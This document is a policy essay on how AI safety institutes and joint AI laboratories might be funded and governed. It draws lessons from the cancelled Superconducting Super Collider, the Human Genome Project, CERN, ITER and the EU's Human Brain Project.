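The Alignment Project has some protection against interference by its funders. Research sponsors help applicants improve their proposals but do not sit on the panel that assesses them. Applicants must declare any other funding. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant, and OpenAI said its money would not influence how the fund chose projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. This is easy to believe for the first round, because the institute had planned to choose the winners three months before OpenAI's announcement.

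However, the fund's rules let each backer score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. This may be necessary to attract 16 organisations with different aims, but it would let a company favour research that suits its own methods. Publishing each backer's criteria and the grants it paid for would let outsiders check whether this happens.

The rules on publishing results are looser still. The institute told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and advised them to check before publishing. A guaranteed right to publish would be better for academic grants, since a company should not be able to hold back a paper about flaws in its own model, though the current approach may be reasonable for a start-up with private investors.

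The Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit, so its finances should be separate from those of the institute that tests the companies' models. It will also have more than one supplier. If its engineers build tools that can switch between models, losing either OpenAI or Anthropic would be expensive but would not stop the work. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which could make the lab less dependent on either company.

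A scientific advisory committee will support the lab, but the government has not yet given details of the committee's membership or powers. Eastern Eye reported in October 2026 that more information about the lab's remit and operations was still to come. Ministers therefore have time to ask both companies for a fixed term, a notice period and a right to publish before the lab's scientists depend on the companies' models.

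## The Superconducting Super Collider and the Human Genome Project

In October 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after the country had spent about $2 billion on it. The Human Genome Project, which Congress was funding at the same time, finished in 2003, more than two years early and roughly on budget. The Department of Energy (DOE) ran the collider and was one of the genome project's two main US funders. Both projects began before the technology they needed was ready.

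The collider needed a 54-mile tunnel south of Dallas. Thousands of superconducting magnets would steer two proton beams around it in opposite directions until they collided, at about 20 times the energy of the best American machine of the time. Physicists hoped the collisions would reveal the Higgs boson, or whatever else gives elementary particles their mass. The genome project set out to read the 3 billion letters of human DNA.

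### The collider's rising estimates

Inflation accounts for part of the widely reported rise in the collider's cost from $4.4 billion to $11 billion, because the first figure is in 1988 prices and the second includes inflation. In the table, "as spent" means the estimate includes expected inflation up to the year of each payment.

| Date | Whose estimate | Constant prices | As spent |
|---|---|---|---|
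| 1987 | DOE | $4.4bn (1988 prices) | $5.3bn |
| January 1989 | DOE | | $5.9bn |
| January 1990 | Collider laboratory | | $7.2bn (price basis not stated) |
| June 1990 | Collider laboratory | $6.57bn (1990 prices) | $7.8bn |
| June 1990 | DOE's reviewers | $7.02bn (1990 prices) | $8.4bn |
| January 1991 | DOE's official baseline | | $8.25bn |
| June 1993 | Congress's auditors | | Over $11bn |

Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, gives the first estimate as both $4.4 billion and $5.9 billion. The Scientist's *The High Cost of Bringing Up Baby* explains that the higher figure includes inflation over eight years of construction. With inflation included, the estimate therefore slightly more than doubled between 1987 and 1993.

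The largest early cost increase came from a redesign, which Physics Today's *Trying Times* itemised in January 1990. Protons would circle the ring about ten million times during the half hour it took to fill, and any that strayed too far would hit the wall of the beam pipe. The laboratory decided to widen the magnet opening from 4 to 5 centimetres ($300 million) and double the energy at which protons entered the ring ($288 million). It also wanted bypass tunnels around the detectors ($230 million), but later postponed them. Together these changes account for $818 million of the $1.3 billion increase. Earlier planners had also underestimated labour costs and manufacturers' profits.

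DOE's deputy secretary, Henson Moore, responded that the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. Fourteen months later the department adopted a baseline of $8.25 billion.

Victor Rezendes of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, described the two parts of the last increase in his testimony, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993). DOE had left out $1.2 billion that it expected to come from other budgets or partners, including $543 million for detectors. A proposal to spread construction over three more years would add at least $1.6 billion. Including the $1.2 billion made the collider look more expensive but did not change what had to be built. Without it, the as-spent estimate still rose by about 86% from 1987.

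Congress had received a good forecast of the collider's cost before construction began. Of the four accelerators that DOE had built in the 1980s, Webre found that two had stayed at or near their budgets, while the others had cost 64% and 122% more than planned. He applied the average increase, 46%, to the collider and got $6.4 billion in 1988 prices. If prices rose by about 4% a year, that equals $6.9 billion in 1990 prices, very close to the $7.02 billion that DOE's reviewers calculated in 1990. Webre was partly lucky, since four projects are a very small sample. Physics Today reported that the energy secretary, John Herrington, had disregarded the study.

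### Delay made the collider dearer

A DOE review committee said the laboratory's 1990 schedule needed more than $1.25 billion a year from 1992 to 1995, and called it "very aggressive". Congress provided $517 million for 1993. President Clinton's first budget, in April 1993, requested $640 million for 1994 and projected less than $600 million a year for the next three years.

A collider laboratory has to pay its managers, engineers and electricity bills however slowly it builds. The laboratory calculated that capping federal funding at $650 million a year would add 18 months and $570 million to the project. With a cap of $550 million, the collider would never be finished, because overheads and inflation would eventually absorb most of the money. DOE's project director thought managers could rearrange the work to cope with smaller budgets, but only up to a point.

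Each cut therefore left Congress with a higher total cost to object to the next year. A programme that depends on yearly appropriations will find this hard to avoid, because its managers cannot promise a final cost without knowing how quickly the money will come.

### The missing foreign money

DOE's 1991 baseline for the collider assumed $1.7 billion from other countries and $875 million from Texas. Webre had warned in 1988 that even the collider's supporters thought the cost-sharing plans were too optimistic.

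By the end of September 1992, foreign contributions came to about $15 million in parts and labour from Russia, China and India, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992). Partners had completed only $3.6 million of the work. Most of the contributions came through an arrangement in which DOE paid Russian and Chinese laboratories up to half of what it had budgeted for a component and counted the rest as their contribution. China, for example, would receive $3.2 million for equipment that the laboratory valued at $7.7 million, and DOE recorded the $4.5 million difference as a Chinese contribution.

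DOE needed more than $1 billion from Japan because it thought it could raise at most $500 million elsewhere. Before deciding, Japanese officials wanted proof that Congress and the president firmly supported the collider, but many members of Congress wanted to see foreign money before they supported it. In January 1993, DOE told Congress it was confident of only $400 million.

The new administration considered asking Japan directly for $1 billion. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, found White House memos from March 1993 about a draft letter from Clinton to Japan's prime minister requesting the money. The National Security Council objected that the letter might make the collider look more important than Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent it.

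### How Congress turned against the collider

| Date | Vote | For the collider | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | House, to proceed with construction | 331 | 92 | 78% |
| June 1992 | House, to end the project | 181 | 232 | 44% |
| September 1992 | House, on a spending bill that included it | 245 | 143 | 63% |
| June 1993 | House, to end the project | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| September 1993 | Senate, to end the project | 57 | 42 | 58% |
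| October 1993 | House, to end the project | 143 | 282 | 34% |

The collider's recovery in September 1992 is less impressive than it looks because members were voting on a whole energy and water bill (AIP, *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged*, 1992). The Senate saved the collider again a year later, but with ten more votes against it than in 1992 (AIP, *Back from the Precipice*, 1993). After the House's final vote, negotiators from the two chambers abandoned the project on 21 October 1993.

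Congress kept the $640 million in that year's budget and redirected it to closing the site (AIP's *It's Over* (1993)), so cancellation saved nothing in the first year. The collider was about one-fifth complete, and contractors had dug between 11 and 15 miles of tunnel, depending on the report.

In its April 1992 testimony, *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider*, GAO predicted that Congress would become more likely to keep funding the collider as the investment grew. Two months later, the House voted for the first time to end the project. Past spending protects a project best when little remains to be spent, as with the British AI computers that kept their funding in 2024. The collider had used $2 billion and still needed about $9 billion.

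### Which explanation fits the dates?

Historians and participants have offered at least a dozen reasons for the Super Collider's cancellation. CHSTM's *Michael Riordan, UC Santa Cruz* includes a summary of *Tunnel Visions*, the history by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, that lists several, including fiscal austerity, cost overruns, a lack of foreign funding and a public impression of mismanagement. The order of events helps to separate the reasons the House first turned against the project from those that later made the damage worse.

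Cost growth made the collider easy to attack, but it does not by itself explain why the House voted against it in June 1992. By then the redesign had been public for more than two years and the $8.25 billion baseline for 17 months. The $11 billion estimate came almost a year after the vote.

The worst publicity about management also came after the first defeat, and so cannot have caused it. In February 1993, GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) reported that the main construction contractor was 51% over its baseline cost and 19% behind schedule. The laboratory's prime contractor, an association of universities, still had no fully working system for tracking costs. DOE replied that these trends were unreliable so early in the project. Such reports may have lost the collider votes in 1993.

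DOE's review committee warned in 1990 that the Super Collider laboratory would have to combine several professional cultures, and physicists soon clashed with engineers from the defence industry over how to run the project. Riordan thinks the engineers' presence in senior posts put off physicists who might otherwise have moved to Texas. He also says that new managers got the project under better control from 1992, just as it was losing support in the House. The improvement did not restore the project's political support in time.

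The Cold War ended early enough to have contributed to the collider's demise. Its end weakened the case for competing in prestige science, and Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, links it to the pressure to reduce deficits. But the space station also had roots in the Cold War, and it survived a House vote by a margin of one in the same week of June 1993 that the collider lost its vote by 130. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) attributes the difference partly to jobs, because the station supported more of them in more places. A one-vote margin is too small to show that the station's design made it much safer from cancellation, but its survival shows that the end of the Cold War did not automatically end a big science project.

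Deficit politics best fits the timing of the House votes against the collider. The House debated a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution a week before it first voted against the project. Dennis Eckart, who sponsored that vote, told the amendment's supporters that they could now "put our votes where our voices were", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992). Jim Slattery, who led the next attempt against the collider in 1993, said members would not have had to worry so much about such projects without a $300 billion deficit.

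The November 1992 election then brought in many members who had promised to cut spending. In the key House vote of October 1993, 81 of the 113 newcomers who voted opposed the collider. Without them, the House would still have voted to end the project, by 201 to 111. That is 64% against, compared with 56% of the whole House in June 1992, so the collider seems to have lost support among experienced members as well. The higher estimate, the bad audits and the lack of foreign money are all plausible reasons for that loss.

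The lack of Japanese money was also part of the second fall. The large foreign payments were not due until fiscal 1994, and the House had already voted against the collider before Japan had to decide. Japanese officials hesitated partly because they had doubts about Congress. A billion dollars from Japan in early 1993 might have changed enough minds, as Riordan suggests, but it would have had to win over about 70 House members.

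Riordan concludes that the collider was too big for one country to pursue. He argues that a machine half as powerful, or an extension of an existing laboratory near Chicago, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson. The extension is the more convincing alternative, because *Tunnel Visions* puts the extra cost of starting from scratch in Texas at about $2 billion. An American collider half as powerful would have been harder to distinguish from Europe's planned machine, and opponents were already asking why the US did not join that project.

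### The genome project's smaller steps

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its leaders told Congress that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 prices and finish by the end of 2005. It finished in April 2003 and cost $2.7 billion in the same prices, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). The institute led the US work with the Department of Energy.

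The Human Genome Project finished early, but it is less certain that it saved money. NHGRI's later account, *The Big Picture*, says that precise accounting was difficult and that the true cost was close to the original $3 billion. The yearly figures for 1988 to 2003 in DOE's *Budget* add up to about $3.8 billion. DOE does not state whether they are adjusted for inflation, but if they are not, inflation would explain much of the difference. These sums also paid for far more than sequencing human DNA, including work on mice and yeast, new technology and research on ethics.

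The Human Genome Project needed much less money in any single year than the collider. Its US budget was $190 million in fiscal 1994, the year for which DOE wanted $640 million for the collider, and rose gradually to $437 million in 2003. Its smaller budget may have protected the project as much as anything its managers did, but comparing two projects cannot fully separate the effects of budget size and management.

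The Human Genome Project's managers also divided the work into stages that were useful separately. Researchers finished a genetic map in September 1994, with twice as many markers as the plan's most ambitious target. It showed the order of known points along the chromosomes, so a team looking for a disease gene could narrow its search without waiting for the full sequence. A more detailed physical map followed in 1998, with 52,000 landmarks instead of the planned 30,000 (DOE's *Research Goals*). Other researchers sequenced the genomes of yeast, bacteria and a roundworm, which biologists wanted regardless of the human sequence.

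From 1996 the Human Genome Project's participants also agreed to release longer stretches of sequence quickly and without restrictions, so university scientists and companies were using the results years before the project ended. Researchers knew of fewer than 100 human disease genes in 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003, although the project was not responsible for every discovery.

If Congress had cancelled the genome project in 1998, biologists would have kept the maps and sequences they already had. The collider could produce no collisions until the ring was complete, so cancellation left 11 to 15 miles of tunnel and a stock of equipment. Less is lost by stopping a project with usable partial results, but such a project also has users who want the next stage and evidence that the last one worked, neither of which the collider's supporters could offer Congress.

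Twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing. They could work on different parts of the genome at the same time, and a delay at one would not have made the others' results useless. But dividing the work among too many centres would have been expensive, so NHGRI and its partners concentrated most of it in a few large ones. Five institutions produced the largest shares.

### Falling costs and a private rival

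Sequencing became cheaper as the genome project went on, whereas each year of delay made the collider more expensive. The public genome project aimed to produce 500 million finished letters of DNA a year for less than 25 cents each. By November 2002 it could produce more than 1.4 billion a year for less than 9 cents each. Sequencing 3 billion letters would cost less than $750 million at the target price and less than $270 million at the 2002 price.

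In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon called Celera, that planned to sequence the human genome privately by 2001. That autumn the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and planned to publish a rough draft first. Both groups announced drafts in June 2000.

Competition from Celera probably explains part of the early finish, but it seems to have changed the order and urgency of the public project's work more than the funding Congress provided. DOE's figures show that US funding for the project grew by 37% in the three years before 1998 and by 30% in the three years after. The public centres could respond this way because a rough draft was worth having. A rival to the collider would have been more dangerous, since it could have made the whole American machine look unnecessary.

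### Gaps and good luck

The sequence that NHGRI declared complete in 2003 covered 99% of the regions that contain genes but only 92% of the whole genome, and it had almost 400 gaps. Another group of researchers filled them in March 2022.

The genome project's leaders had partly set their own definition of completion. *The Human Cell Atlas* notes that scientists agreed what would count as a "finished" genome only in the last third of the project. They allowed for stretches that existing technology could not read reliably. This makes the claim of early completion less impressive, but the standard was still demanding, at less than one error in 10,000 letters, and outsiders could check it. The missing regions seemed to contain few genes. Postponing the final 8% by 19 years did little harm to most users, whereas a particle accelerator with 8% of its ring missing would not work.

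Sceptics have a stronger objection, which is that the Human Genome Project depended on improvements in sequencing technology. Scientists began discussing the project before automated sequencing machines existed. In 1996, its leaders still thought sequencing was too slow and expensive for the main task. If costs had stopped falling, the original budget would not have covered everything the project achieved.

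The Human Genome Project's planners took a risk by relying on future inventions, and other projects that did so have failed. But they reduced the risk in two ways. They funded improvements to the sequencing machines, and they did not begin large-scale sequencing of the human genome until they had made maps, practised on smaller genomes and run trials. Much of the improvement came from refining one established method, which was less risky than depending on a completely new one.

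The collider's managers had less freedom to wait. By October 1988, when Webre wrote, DOE had built eight full prototypes of the main magnet, and only two had been even partly successful. Texas won the site contest soon afterwards, and the laboratory developed the magnets while it prepared the site and later dug the tunnel. In 1993 many of the hardest parts were still to come. Congress was annoyed by how much it had already spent, and the project needed more money before it could produce a result.

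### What an AI safety institute shares with each project

Like the genome project, an AI safety institute produces usable results before its work is complete. Evaluators elsewhere could keep using the UK institute's Inspect software even if the institute closed. However, reports on AI models go out of date much faster than gene maps, which stay accurate for decades, so an institute has to keep producing results to keep its users.

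A programme also has to let people see its results. The genome centres released their data to thousands of scientists, many of whom would have complained if the releases had stopped. As long as the US centre can't publish its model reports, a member of Congress who wants to defend its budget has little new work to point to. Companies and agencies that receive confidential results may be valuable allies, but they can't publicly defend work they have seen in confidence.

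Like the genome project, the international network of AI safety institutes is spread across several centres, but its members have not divided up a single task. If one institute closes, the others may carry on, but they will not necessarily do its work. Dividing the tests among the institutes would make the network more like the genome consortium, but it would require companies to give several governments access to the same models. That is difficult because some companies will not always give access to even one government.

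Spreading jobs around the country helped the space station politically, but it would win little support for an institute with 100 or 200 staff. Research grants to universities in many regions might win some. The work probably benefits from keeping scarce specialists together, as the large sequencing centres did.

It is less clear whether unit costs will rise or fall. Software makes a standard test cheap to repeat on a new model, which favours the institutes. If the US centre met NIST's targets for model reports on a constant budget of $27 million, the average budget per report would fall from about $3.4 million in 2027 to $2.3 million in 2029, although that budget would also cover other work. But experts have to replace tests that stop being useful as models improve, and their time is not getting cheaper. The cost of each useful answer may therefore rise while the cost of each test falls.

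The public computers that institutes rely on are more like the collider than the genome project, because nobody can use them until the government has spent heavily. They are less risky if engineers can install and open them in stages.

AI safety testing has no defined endpoint comparable to the Human Genome Project's goal of a complete sequence. Developers keep releasing new models, so nobody can say that an institute has completed 60% of its task. Every budget renewal therefore becomes an argument about whether the work should continue at all. Failure is also easy to hide, because nobody can show that an institute is late in finishing work that has no agreed end.

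A clear endpoint does not protect a project on its own, though. The collider had a very clear one, a collision energy of 40 trillion electron volts, but it mainly helped critics measure how far the project still had to go. The genome project benefited from its endpoint because the stages along the way were useful and because its leaders could define "finished" to fit what the technology allowed.

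An institute could set itself smaller tasks that it can finish. It might promise to complete a standard set of tests within two weeks of receiving a model, or to deliver a method for checking one type of safeguard by a fixed date. Targets for speed and coverage would be better than a target for the number of reports, which managers could raise by testing easy models. Managers should also record separately the models that companies refused to share, so that a lack of access does not look like slow work.

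The National Human Genome Research Institute was a permanent body running a temporary project. On the day it declared the human genome complete, it published a plan for its next period of research, which included looking for ways to sequence anyone's genome for less than $1,000.

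## Projects funded by several governments: CERN, ITER and the Human Brain Project

European governments have shared the cost of particle physics since 1954 through CERN, a laboratory near Geneva. Some politicians and researchers want a similar joint laboratory for AI, and others want an international body to monitor the companies that build frontier models. CERN, the ITER fusion reactor and the EU's Human Brain Project are useful comparisons because each collected its members' contributions differently.

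### A joint laboratory

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a research council that would pool Europe's AI resources, much as CERN does for physics (Reddel and Pataki, *Op-ed*, 2024). The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, set out a detailed version in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). It estimates that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable, and then build large AI systems. Its founding members would be European countries and Canada.

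No laboratory on that scale exists. The European Commission has started a more modest "virtual institute" that brings together resources for using AI in science, according to its *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025).

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a much smaller laboratory than the one the think tank proposed. It will start with more than €1 billion, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. Companies including the American chip maker AMD have promised €800 million over five years, an average of €160 million a year. The think tank's plan called for at least €10 billion a year. The seven countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. That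 is equivalent to running about 11,400 processors nonstop.

Much of this is still uncertain. The companies are contributing a mix of cash, computing time and engineering help, and the founders have not said how much money the laboratory will receive, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The countries still have to set up the public consortium that will own the laboratory, which is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The founders want EFAI to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and simulation, so it is not mainly a safety programme.

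### An international monitor

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed a monitoring body in a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds. The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission.

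The word "explore" commits the signatories to very little. The appeal is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The US, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and the leading AI companies are nearly all American or Chinese.

Even the two sponsors favour different forums. Stubb would prefer a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, while Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the idea, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. At a summit in Barbados in November, two months after the appeal, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking governments to begin discussing a common framework for AI risks (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety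 Framework*).

The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks a global agreement is the wrong priority. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that negotiating one would take years while companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the US could prosecute them under existing laws (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is probably right about the time, but governments can enforce their own laws while they negotiate, and they will not learn from national enforcement what companies in other countries are building.

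### CERN: cash shares

CERN's members pay in cash. Each country's share depends on its national income, averaged over recent years.

A laboratory that needs €100 million a year could divide the bill among three members in proportion to national income. Members with incomes of €3,000 billion, €1,500 billion and €500 billion would pay €60 million, €30 million and €10 million. If the smallest left, the others could pay about €67 million and €33 million, or the laboratory could manage with 10% less. The departure would not take away any particular magnet or building, because one member's money can replace another's. Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and the laboratory kept operating in its absence.

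With a standing formula, CERN also does not have to find new partners for each machine, which the Texas collider's managers tried and failed to do. CERN pays for its colliders mainly out of its regular budget. When the cost of its Large Hadron Collider rose sharply in 2001, it cut other research, borrowed money and took longer to build the machine. The collider started up in 2008, and in 2012 physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, which the Texas machine was also meant to look for.

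CERN's regular budget would not be enough to pay for its proposed next collider, which would be built in a 91-kilometre tunnel and cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. Most of the money would come from that annual budget, but CERN also needs outside contributions. The members will consider approving the project around 2028, if CERN has found the money by then.

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest long commitments like those of CERN, whose treaty barred founding members from withdrawing for at least seven years. They also estimate that an AI chip lasts four years on average, so a seven-year commitment would have to pay for replacing all the laboratory's computers at least once.

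It is hard to persuade finance ministers to pay their country's share in cash, because the country may pay a large sum while most of the contracts go to other countries. ITER's members chose a method that avoids this problem.

### ITER: parts instead of money

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US. They contribute mainly by making parts, so each member spends most of its money at home and its engineers learn how to build a fusion reactor.

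ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, has nine sectors, four made by South Korea and five by Europe. Europe's last sector arrived in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026), after a 16-year process (Genova 24, *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter*, 2026).

Engineers cannot close the ring without all nine sectors, and extra money from Japan would not produce a missing European one. If, for illustration, each sector had a 90% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, the chance of all nine arriving on time would be only 39%, and a large machine has many more than nine essential parts.

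Faulty parts can be worse than late ones. In late 2021, tests found leaks in the thermal shield, which protects ITER's very cold magnets from heat. Engineers traced the leaks to cracks in the cooling pipes and decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe. They also had to lift out a section of the reactor they had already installed, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026). Some vessel sectors also needed repairs to their edges before they could be welded together.

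In 2024 ITER's managers replaced the schedule they had been using since 2016.

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Brief low-energy test ("first plasma") | 2025 | Dropped |
| Start of research | After later assembly stages | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's main purpose is to produce energy from deuterium and tritium, and the planned date for this is now four years later than in the 2016 schedule. The total delay is longer, because the 2016 schedule was itself a revision. News reports usually call ITER nine or ten years late because they compare the test planned for 2025 with the start of operation in 2034. The 2025 test would have had "relatively minimal scientific value", according to ITER (2024), whereas the machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete and will run for 27 months of research.

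Contributions in kind explain only part of the delays. In a presentation, ITER's Alain Becoulet listed late deliveries and poor quality, but also trouble with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". A project with a single owner could have had all of these problems, but it could have switched suppliers more easily, because an ITER member that has spent years developing a part will not readily give up the contract.

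ITER's total cost is hard to determine. Its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said in 2024 that the project's delay would add €5 billion, but he would not give a total because in-kind funding is so complex, Physics World reported in *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. ITER credits members with an agreed value for each part, which may differ greatly from what they paid to make it. Without a reliable total, outsiders can't measure how much the cost has grown from the original baseline.

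ITER has recently done better. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of nine large modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Barabaschi (2025) called the previous two years' performance on schedule and cost "unprecedented". The progress is real, although he was measuring it against a new and easier timetable. The next module was due to be installed at the start of December, and any delay to it would set back the whole project (24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*).

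Members' dependence on one another also makes ITER hard to stop. Congress could cancel the Texas collider on its own, but no single member can cancel ITER. Removing a member is difficult too. Russia still has a role in the project despite EU sanctions, as Euronews reported in *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

### The Human Brain Project: a grant and partners' own projects

The EU chose the Human Brain Project in 2013 as one of its two "flagship" research projects, with an announced budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The EU was to provide about half, and national governments and other partners the rest. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led the project, wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer.

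The EU's grant, half of the budget, paid for a core programme that the project's leaders could direct. Partners were to provide the other half, mostly by paying for related projects of their own, which the leaders could encourage but not control. The headline figure of €1 billion therefore depended on national funders and hundreds of outside scientists wanting to take part.

By 2014 the leaders of the Human Brain Project had drawn up a plan for its next phase that removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core programme. Many neuroscientists also thought it was far too early to simulate a whole brain. In July, more than 150 scientists sent the European Commission an open letter, which hundreds more later signed. The signatories argued that the project was too narrow and badly governed, asked for an independent review, and said they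 would refuse to apply for the partner projects if the Commission did not act. The threat was shrewd because the partner projects were meant to bring in half of the budget, which the EU could not supply itself.

The Commission and the project accepted mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a large German research centre. His committee reported in March 2015 and largely agreed with the critics. It found that a small group held too many of the roles in proposing, making and supervising decisions. The project's members dissolved the three-person executive committee, on which Markram sat, and gave its powers to a larger board. They also brought cognitive neuroscience back into the project's core. Over the following years the project shifted from simulating a whole brain towards building tools for other researchers.

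The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulated human brain, and its total funding fell well short of €1 billion. It did produce a detailed digital atlas of the human brain, computers whose chips imitate nerve cells, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software that scientists still use. Its researchers also built models of individual patients' brains, which doctors have tested for planning epilepsy surgery.

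The Human Brain Project failed to deliver what Markram had promised, but it was reasonably successful at producing research tools. A programme set up to build such tools might have produced them sooner and with less fighting. The change of governance probably saved the project, but it took up much of the leaders' second year and meant giving up their main goal.

The quarrel started over which research belonged in the core programme, and so who would get the EU's money. The same could happen at EFAI. A committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help to choose its leaders, its first research topics and the rules for allocating public computing time. Some members, or their colleagues, may well want that time themselves. It would be sensible to settle who may apply, and who must stay out of the decisions, before the first allocation.

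### Is AI safety anything like particle physics?

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and finding it still mattered when CERN did so in 2012. A laboratory can plan for decades around a question that stable. Questions in AI safety change faster, and a model can be out of date before several governments have agreed to study it. In 2026 Germany allocated €125 million of its own money to new European AI laboratories rather than wait for a joint effort. Jano Costard, who runs such programmes at Germany's innovation agency, said competition was moving too fast to wait for others (TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026)).

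CERN's treaty also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Members lose nothing by sharing research on the Higgs boson, but a paper on how to break an AI model's safeguards could help criminals. Research that makes models more reliable may also make them more useful to an army or a competitor.

ITER's members include the US, China and Russia, which is encouraging. But these countries have little to lose by sharing what they learn, because commercial fusion power is still far off. By contrast, companies already earn money from frontier AI models, and governments already use them for defence.

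Even if every member paid its share in cash, a monitoring body would also need access to the models, which only the few countries with leading AI companies could arrange. That access would in effect be a contribution in kind. If the US government told its companies not to cooperate, money from 20 other governments could not replace the access, and the body could have a good budget but no models to test. The missing signatures on the Finnish and Norwegian appeal therefore matter more than its length.

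Those who still favour a joint laboratory would modify the CERN model. Petropoulos and colleagues would borrow from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme directors wide freedom to choose projects. The laboratory could then change direction without needing every government's agreement to a new plan. In-house teams would handle the secret work. Full members would pay more and have access to sensitive models, while partial members would get only the less sensitive research.

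To address the complaint that treaties take too long, they would set up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, a type of EU body that can take money from governments and companies. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's joint supercomputing programme, has this legal form and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

Another good argument for a joint laboratory is that it could study models it had built itself. Its researchers would know exactly how each model was trained and would not need a company's permission to test it, whereas the UK institute has neither advantage with commercial models.

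This reply addresses speed and secrecy fairly well, but staff and money less well. EuroHPC opened quickly and then had trouble hiring. In a report on 2023, the EU's auditors found that it had recruited only 21 more people, for a total of 36, which EuroHPC blamed partly on a shortage of specialists. To make hiring easier, Petropoulos and colleagues want the new laboratory to avoid EuroHPC's restrictions on pay and nationality, but the pool of experts would be just as small.

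The budget is harder to defend. The International Center for Future Generations first estimated in 2024, in *CERN for AI*, that keeping up with the leading companies' computing would cost €30–35 billion. That would probably no longer be enough, because American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. A laboratory that concentrated on safety could spend much less by studying open-weight models and training smaller ones, but it would miss some dangers that appear only in the largest models.

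Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, said in 2025 that the EU should make better use of what it already had, including EuroHPC, "instead of reinventing the wheel" (Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025)). That would at least avoid a long dispute over where to build a new facility.

Governments and the European Parliament are negotiating the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which gives supporters of a larger programme a deadline. In November 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists called for a large AI budget, including new research institutes that the EU and its member states would fund together. They warned that money left out of this budget would not be available before 2035 (IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026)).

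### The network of institutes

Governments already have a much cheaper way of working together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024). It has no common budget. Each of its ten members pays its own staff and decides what to work on, so the network didn't need a treaty, a funding formula or a building.

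In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network removed "safety" from its name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

The members' joint work has mostly concerned testing methods. After the joint model tests of February 2025, they tried out methods for testing AI agents in several languages. They later met in Seoul to continue work on their guide to good practice. Two institutes can give the same model the same task and get different results because one allowed it more attempts or translated the instructions badly. If they agree on a method, a small institute can rely on a larger one's results and spend its own money on other questions, such as how a model behaves in Swahili.

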